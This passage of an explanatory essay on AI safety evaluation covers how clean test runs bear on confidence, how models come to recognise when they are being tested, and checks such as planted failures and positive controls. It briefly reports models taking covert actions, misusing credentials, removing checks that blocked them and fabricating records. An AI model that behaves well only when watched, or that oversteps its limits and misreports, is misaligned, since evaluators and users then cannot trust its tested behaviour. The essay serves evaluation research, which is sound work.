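If a safe system always gives clean results, the probability that a system is safe after a clean run is the starting probability divided by P(clean), the overall probability of such a run. A clean run can't lower the probability of safety, because P(clean) is at most 1. As samples are added, the probability of safety may still level off below certainty, because a test oracle that wrongly labels unsafe outputs as safe also gives clean results.

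Whether a long clean run is suspicious depends on how many flags or failures a working test would have produced on an acceptable model. Zero is suspicious if such a test would have produced seven. If it would have produced none, more clean results can't reduce confidence in the verdict, though they may stop increasing it.

### Models that recognise tests

An unsafe model could pass every trial by recognising that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Evaluators can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning. In tests with OpenAI, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research compared early and late versions of a model from an experimental run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results (*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, 2025). The share of samples in which the model explicitly mentioned being evaluated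 rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

Apollo Research and OpenAI also trained two models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules. OpenAI's o3 took such actions in 13% of tests before the training and 0.4% afterwards, but it also mentioned being evaluated more often, in 4.5% of samples instead of 2.3%. In separate experiments, Apollo Research found that reasoning about being evaluated made o3 less likely to take covert actions, so recognizing the tests may explain part of the improvement. If the percentages come from the same tests, o3 mentioned being evaluated too rarely for explicit recognition to explain most of the improvement, though unspoken recognition could explain more.

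Removing such mentions from the training examples may not help. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a member of the team says they filtered these mentions out of the examples at the start of the anti-scheming training. The mentions still became more common as training went on.

A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models can tell tests from real use when asked. The team, which includes researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, gave 12 models transcripts of both. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than that company's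 older ones.

This measurement has its own bias, because every model judged conversations written by Claude models to be more realistic, and including different models' conversations could change the ranking. Li and colleagues recommend using real conversations from the same model family as the one under test. They also stress that they measured the ability to identify a test when asked. A model with that ability may not consider whether it is being tested during an actual test, or may not change its behaviour if it does.

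Evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested, and another which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, its newest leading model in September 2026, is also inconclusive, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, he writes that the model is much more aware of evaluations than its predecessors, with evidence in both directions on how much this matters. In one passage he quotes, the model decides against hijacking a compiler because it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". This is good behaviour, but it may depend on the model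 expecting researchers to find out.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen examined whether six models respected warnings. They compared a safety test with similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Every model did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models mentioned being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test cases and 5% to 24% of real ones.

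How the models interpreted the test's purpose seems to have mattered most. They succeeded in 61% of attempts when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but in only 23% when they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions. Some scenarios may have been easier to misread and also harder to pass, so these figures don't prove that the misreading caused the failures. Hsu and Arnesen also caution that they could only roughly match test cases to real ones.

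If models generally behaved worse in tests, a clean result would understate how safe they are. The o3 experiments suggest the opposite, so an evaluator can't apply one standard correction for evaluation awareness and has to measure the effect for each model and each kind of test. Sometimes evaluators conclude that they can't reach a verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

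### One policy behind every response

Kaur gives a general argument that more trials may not help in this situation. Suppose a model that recognises a test adopts a single policy, such as "refuse everything harmful", that governs all its responses. Whether the model is safe then affects the responses only through the policy. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, the responses can't carry more information about the model's safety than the policy itself does.

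The three possibilities at the start of this section involve only two policies, "never fail" and "fail 1% of the time". With unlimited trials, the evaluator would learn exactly which one the model follows. But a safe model and a hidden dangerous one both follow "never fail", so learning that the model follows that policy wouldn't prove it safe. The evaluator starts with one bit of uncertainty about whether the model is safe, and learning the policy removes about 0.76 bits on average. If every unsafe model followed "never fail", learning the policy would not reduce the uncertainty.

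Kaur acknowledges that this does not fully prove that evaluators face a tight limit. The theorem shows that the policy sets a limit but not how low it is, and a policy that differs greatly between safe and unsafe models would reveal a lot. The argument also assumes that one policy covers the whole test. If a model recognises only some trials, the others can still expose it. Suppose it fails on 1% of requests when it doesn't recognise the test, and recognises nine trials in ten at random. It then fails on 0.1% of all trials, and 2,995 clean trials would rule that rate out at 95% confidence. If it always recognises the trials on which it would otherwise fail, no number of clean trials will rule out failures outside the test.

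### What to add instead of another clean trial

The easiest check is to mix known harmful responses into the ones the grader receives. In the grader example, 500 responses without a flag left a 57% probability that the model was safe. If the grader flags one of these harmful responses, the evaluator knows that the test isn't broken in the way described, and the probability rises to 99%. Another 500 unflagged responses would instead have lowered it from 57% to 50%.

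Planted failures have to go through the same software as ordinary responses, and they should resemble the failures the evaluator is worried about. Even then, they show only whether the test would detect a failure, not whether the prompts would make a dangerous model fail, so the 9.1% limit in the first example would remain.

The evaluator can also check the prompts by running the whole procedure on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur's red-team calculation requires this test, which scientists call a positive control. If ten independent red-team campaigns all succeed against the reference model, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the procedure's success rate against that model is at least 74%.

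Applying this rate to the new model assumes that it would be as easy to expose as the reference. Kaur points out that if the new model behaves differently when it recognises a test and the reference doesn't, the control makes the procedure look better than it is. A more demanding control is a model trained to behave differently under test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment with such a model, in which researchers adjusted its internal activity and got it to behave during a test as it did with real users. This control shows whether the procedure can expose this problem, but adjusting a model's internal activity requires access that outside evaluators often lack.

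Comparing test results with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, measures the gap between them and can show whether a clean result carries over to deployment, which another clean trial can't. A new model has no public record yet, but its developer may have records of internal use. Replaying real conversations in a simulation is a weaker substitute because, according to an OpenAI warning reported by Infobae, inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can reveal that the situation is artificial. Records of real use have limits too, because rare failures may not have happened yet and someone has to recognise those that have.

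Finally, the evaluator can add a different kind of evidence, which might expose what the test misses. Suppose an investigation would catch 80% of the unsafe models that never fail under test, and would never flag a safe one. If it finds nothing, the 9.1% limit falls to 2.0%. OpenAI gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for misbehaviour. According to Infobae, these audits found models that had used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records. A model might still recognise an audit by AI agents as a test, so evidence from real use or from the model's internals may be more independent.

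Combining two kinds of evidence usually helps, but only if they don't share a fault. Littlewood and Wright combine testing with formal verification, a mathematical check that software meets its specification. In one example, the claim has a 12% probability of being false after either method alone, and 4.5% after both. In another, 10,006 clean tests alone give 99.96% confidence, but adding a successful verification lowers it to 96.7%. In that example, the assessor believed that almost no real software would pass verification against a correct specification, so passing suggested that the specification was wrong.

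For an AI model, the shared fault could be the written definition of a harmful response. If the grader, the planted failures and the audit are all based on a definition that leaves out some kind of harm, all three can give reassuring results while the model causes that harm. A second team could reduce this risk by writing its own definition before it sees the first one.
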